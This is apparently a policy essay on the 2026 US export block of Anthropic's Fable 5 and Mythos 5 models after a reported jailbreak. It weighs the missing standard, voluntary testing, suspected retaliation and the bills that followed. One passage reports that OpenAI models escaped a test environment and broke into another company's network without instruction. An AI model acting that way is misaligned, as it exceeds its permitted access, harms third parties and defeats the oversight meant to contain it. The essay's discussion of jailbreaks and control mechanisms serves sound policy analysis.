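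It is difficult to trace any new European spending to the block. The €422 billion package and the Commission's plan for AI "gigafactories" (the very large computing centres that Stargardter mentions) came before it. Politicians used the block to argue for spending they already supported. One small project deals more directly with access to models like Mythos. The Commission, ENISA and the EU's Joint Research Centre are building a secure platform for testing advanced models, which they plan to finish by the end of 2026. They will still need American companies to supply many of the models.

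## Whether the decision was fair and who should have such a power

Europeans mostly objected that the block treated allies as outsiders. In Washington, people argued about how Lutnick had reached his decision. Critics complained that he had applied no stated standard, that he had left similar models from other companies alone, and that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others. For example, an official with no stated standard may still treat every company alike.

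### The missing standard

On June 18, U.S. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. They wanted a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick first eased the block.

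No reply has become public, though later events answered some of the questions. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review, and he attributed the technical assessment to CAISI. Lutnick's June 30 letter listed what Anthropic had promised, but other developers still don't know what a model must be able to do, or how badly its safeguards must fail, before BIS acts.

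The mere existence of a jailbreak can't be the standard for blocking a model. Reddie pointed out that a model nobody can jailbreak is unattainable in practice, so that standard would rule out every useful model on the market. A workable standard has to specify how much a jailbreak must unlock. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) made this point in an August 3 letter to Lutnick and other senior officials, asking how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks, flaws that a company can repair, and capabilities that create an unacceptable risk.

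The department can fairly say that nobody had written a standard because nobody had faced this problem before. Regulators often decide the first few cases individually and write the rule afterwards. This is a better excuse for having no standard on June 12 than for giving no explanation since. The day after the letter, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay co-published by Just Security, criticized Washington for having no plan for such a case.

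Kessler took roughly the department's position when the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him on July 14. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether public rules would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen." On this account, the department restricted Anthropic's models before the government had worked out how to judge them.

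In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) opened the budget hearing by describing his bureau's mission as protecting America's critical technology and supply chains. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. According to S&P Global (2026), Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly arrived in private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That may be true in general, but it is in tension with his prediction of public rules for AI models.

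### How voluntary the testing was

The administration had a process for new models, at least on paper. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells officials to build classified tests of cyber abilities, which the NSA director will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

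Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework, so it was unfinished when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Even a finished framework would not have supplied the missing standard, because the order doesn't say what test result should keep a model off the market. The NSA's threshold only determines which models are strong enough to be worth testing. And because the tests are classified, a hospital or bank that relies on a model can't find out how close it came to the threshold.

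The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for releasing new models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence. That requirement doesn't strictly conflict with the order, because another clause preserves the departments' existing legal powers and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer that read the order on June 3 could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need permission to release a model.

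When Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for companies that skip this process. His answer makes it harder to accept that the process is "voluntary."

Whether the early testing is voluntary depends on why BIS would send a letter to a developer that declined it. If BIS sends the letter because it discovers a serious danger after the model's release, the testing was still voluntary, because the developer took a risk and would have faced the same letter over the same danger whether or not it had accepted the testing. If BIS sends the letter because the developer declined, the testing is compulsory in practice. Kessler's answer, as S&P Global reports it, is closer to the second case. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) had already described the order as "voluntary in form", with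 mandatory implications.

Anthropic's experience makes the threat a weaker reason to volunteer for testing. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the company says officials approved the release, yet the letter came three days later. A developer might conclude that taking part takes up to 30 days and gives it no protection. The government could make volunteering more attractive by promising not to restrict a model that had passed its tests unless new facts came to light. Officials could still have acted on Amazon's report under that promise, but they would have had to say what was new in it.

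### Whether rivals got easier treatment

The House members also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. In *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, Duncan (2026) summed up part of their letter as asking whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. In mid-June the answer seemed to be no, as Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

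Whether that was unfair depends on what is being compared. Anthropic compared what Amazon's technique produced, while officials compared the models' full abilities. The officials' test is reasonable, but they never published the threshold they based on Mythos, so OpenAI could not know how far below it GPT-5.5 was.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is a better comparison. On June 26, OpenAI released it to a short list of partners that the government had approved, Semafor reported. The five senators wrote that OpenAI had limited public access "following discussions with the Administration". Also on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on his own list. For a few days, the two companies' strongest new models were available on broadly similar terms, which is decent evidence that officials had not singled out Anthropic for scrutiny.

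Officials did impose the limits differently on the two companies. OpenAI held its model back before release, so no customer lost access to it. OpenAI is not known to have received a licence requirement, and its foreign engineers presumably kept working. Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, and its foreign engineers lost access to their own company's model for two weeks. Officials would probably say that this reflects how the companies behaved, since OpenAI agreed to limits and Anthropic released first and argued afterwards. That distinction is fair if Anthropic ignored a request to wait, but the company disputes that anyone had objected to the release.

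OpenAI's gentler treatment also has a drawback, because a company that limits its model after a conversation with officials has no order to appeal. The senators asked what legal authority supports changes that officials request informally while an export control remains possible. Public information doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed willingly or because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

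A more serious incident followed in July. According to the senators, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. No export control on OpenAI over this has become public. The contrast with the response to Amazon's report is better evidence of the limits of export law than of favouritism, because OpenAI was testing the models internally and a ban on foreign users would not have prevented the break-in. BIS can use export law to quickly block foreign users from a model, but the law gives it no obvious way to prevent a model from escaping a test environment in the US.

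### The suspicion of retaliation

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein called the label legally dubious, and in mid-June Anthropic was still fighting it in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls. He defended the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever", writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

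Hegseth's remark shows that a cabinet member was pleased and still angry, but not that he had any part in the decision. The Commerce Department sent the letter, and the published accounts of the calls to Amodei mention Bessent and Lutnick, not Hegseth. Hegseth's one institutional link to the decision is the NSA, which is part of his department and had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But the NSA is one of the few agencies able to judge how dangerous a hacking tool is, so its interest needs no political explanation.

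Amazon's role makes a plot less likely. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Semafor reported that other companies had given similar warnings. Together, these facts make it very likely that officials were responding to a real report. They are weaker evidence that the response was unbiased, because officials can react more harshly to an honest warning when they dislike the company involved.

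The quick settlement is also evidence against retaliation, though perhaps weak evidence. Officials who wanted to ruin Anthropic would be unlikely to have lifted the block after 18 days, or to have put US government agencies on the first list of organisations to get Mythos 5 back. But they had reasons to lift the block whatever their motive for imposing it. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A short block can also still punish a company, especially if the official who lifts it keeps the right to reimpose it.

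There is better evidence that officials had a smaller political motive, annoyance at how Anthropic behaved on June 12 itself. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". If cooperation was the issue, officials should first have explained what cooperation required, and 90 minutes by telephone was a poor way to do that.

Retaliation for the Pentagon dispute is therefore possible but unproven. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials would have made the same demand of OpenAI over the same report, because the department published neither a standard nor its findings about Fable 5. This makes the missing standard the most damaging complaint. With a written finding, critics could have compared Anthropic's case with OpenAI's, and the department could have cleared itself of retaliation.

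### Amodei's proposal

On June 10, two days before Lutnick blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block models and should treat the most advanced ones like aircraft. An outside body would test each model for its risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei added that the power must extend only to those four risks and that the law must protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

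According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and critics would likely accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its lead. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. According to the comparison in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot stop a release, and most of what would make the plan work has yet to be built.

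Lutnick's letter loosely met Amodei's first condition, since the worry behind the letter was cyberattacks, but it did not meet the second, so Anthropic got only part of what it had asked for. In its June 12 statement, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Its complaint was about the procedure and the facts of its own case.

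Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published with the essay. The framework offers lawmakers several ways to keep an agency in check:

- The agency could have to sue the developer, with temporary restrictions available in an emergency.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as an outside evaluator's finding of a significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger.
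- It could have to hold all models of equal ability to the same standard, with a fast appeal to a court.

The framework excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer, so Amazon could not have served as the outside evaluator. If lawmakers had also adopted the second safeguard, CAISI's own tests would not have been enough either. Officials would have had to take Amazon's report to an approved evaluator and wait. This protects a company against an official with a grudge, but it is slow in the most likely kind of emergency, when someone unexpected finds a flaw in a model that is already on sale.

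### A letter, a rule or a statute

A private letter is fast and keeps the danger secret, which can be useful because people may learn a jailbreak from a public notice that describes it. But it also lets officials act without persuading anyone outside their own department, and outsiders can't tell a mistake or an act of spite from a good decision.

A public rule would treat comparable companies alike, but developers could build their models to fall just under its threshold. A rule also works better for abilities known in advance than for unexpected ones in a particular model.

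Congress could combine speed with review. The most developed attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on July 23. The sponsors listed in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) include Obernolte and Franklin, who had both signed the letter to Lutnick. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the risk is that the model helps someone make a weapon, including a cyber weapon, it counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available.

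Anthropic has since written its own bill, and Politico published a confidential draft of it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft uses nearly the same figures for deaths and damage, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything.

| Design | Who decides | What the government must show | How the company can answer |
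|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | The Commerce Department alone | An unacceptable risk, with no duty to publish reasons | Apply for a licence, or sue with little help from the usual review law |
| Public BIS rule | The Commerce Department, for every company at once | That a model meets the published threshold | Comment on the rule and apply for a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, with written reasons | A hearing in the department, then a federal court |
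| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at the department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the set thresholds | Argue before the judge decides |

#### June under the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Lutnick could still have acted on June 12. A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order, and he could have skipped the usual notice and chance to fix the problem by stating in writing that the risk was too urgent for either. But the order would have had to describe the danger and any repair that could have removed it, give a timeline for compliance, and list the conditions for lifting the order. He could also have limited the order to Fable 5, or to particular uses.

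Anthropic would not necessarily have got its models back any sooner. A provisional order can last 45 days, so this one could have run until July 27. If the company had asked for a hearing on the first day, the Secretary could have taken until July 12 to decide, and courts could have heard only constitutional claims until he made the order final. The company could have got the fastest answer by asking him to withdraw the order, a request he must grant or refuse within 14 days. That deadline would have been June 26, the day Lutnick eased the real block. But at a hearing, the Secretary would have had to give the company everything he relied on, and he would have had the burden of justifying the order.

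Lutnick would also have had to defend the much harder claim that the bypass was a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass did not meet that definition. He could have argued instead that it suggested a way to reach Mythos's full abilities, and a hearing officer could then have asked for the tests that supported this.

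The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This leaves a gap for restrictions justified on other grounds. Lutnick's letter referred to foreign military intelligence, and neither of the news agencies that described it reported any claim about a catastrophe. A future Secretary could send the same letter under the same regulation and argue that the new law doesn't apply. A court might reject that argument, because the bill also covers restrictions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming export controls in the exclusivity clause.

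#### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic's October draft deals with the risk of arbitrary decisions more thoroughly. It would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Judges can act within hours when necessary, but by Anthropic's account the department had only verbal evidence on June 12, and it would very probably have lost in court.

Safety advocates thought the draft protected companies too much. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, said the draft made it much harder to block a dangerous model than the FRONTIER Act would, and set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

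The criticism of the evaluators is hard to answer because Anthropic had made it first. In its June framework, the company warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that governments explore a licensing system, and in his essay Amodei described private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect. The court requirement was already among the options in June, but after the block the company had an obvious reason to prefer it and a better argument for it. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

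### Congress and BIS up to December

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another House bill, introduced the same day by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require companies to build the technical means to do so. The two bills would give similar powers to different departments, so Congress could not sensibly pass both as written.

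In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Cruz said he aimed to prevent biological and nuclear catastrophes, but a bill limited to those would not have covered the cyber risk behind the June order.

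The five senators who wrote on August 3 asked the administration to provide its standards, legal authorities and appeal process within 30 days. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after June 12. That rise reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour, but the senators' worry matches what security chiefs were saying about backup suppliers. No answer has become public.

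BIS does not appear to have published the rules that Kessler predicted in July. Its November rule on remote access covers chips, not the release of models. As of December, developers have little besides the letter Anthropic received to help them work out what would prompt a similar one.
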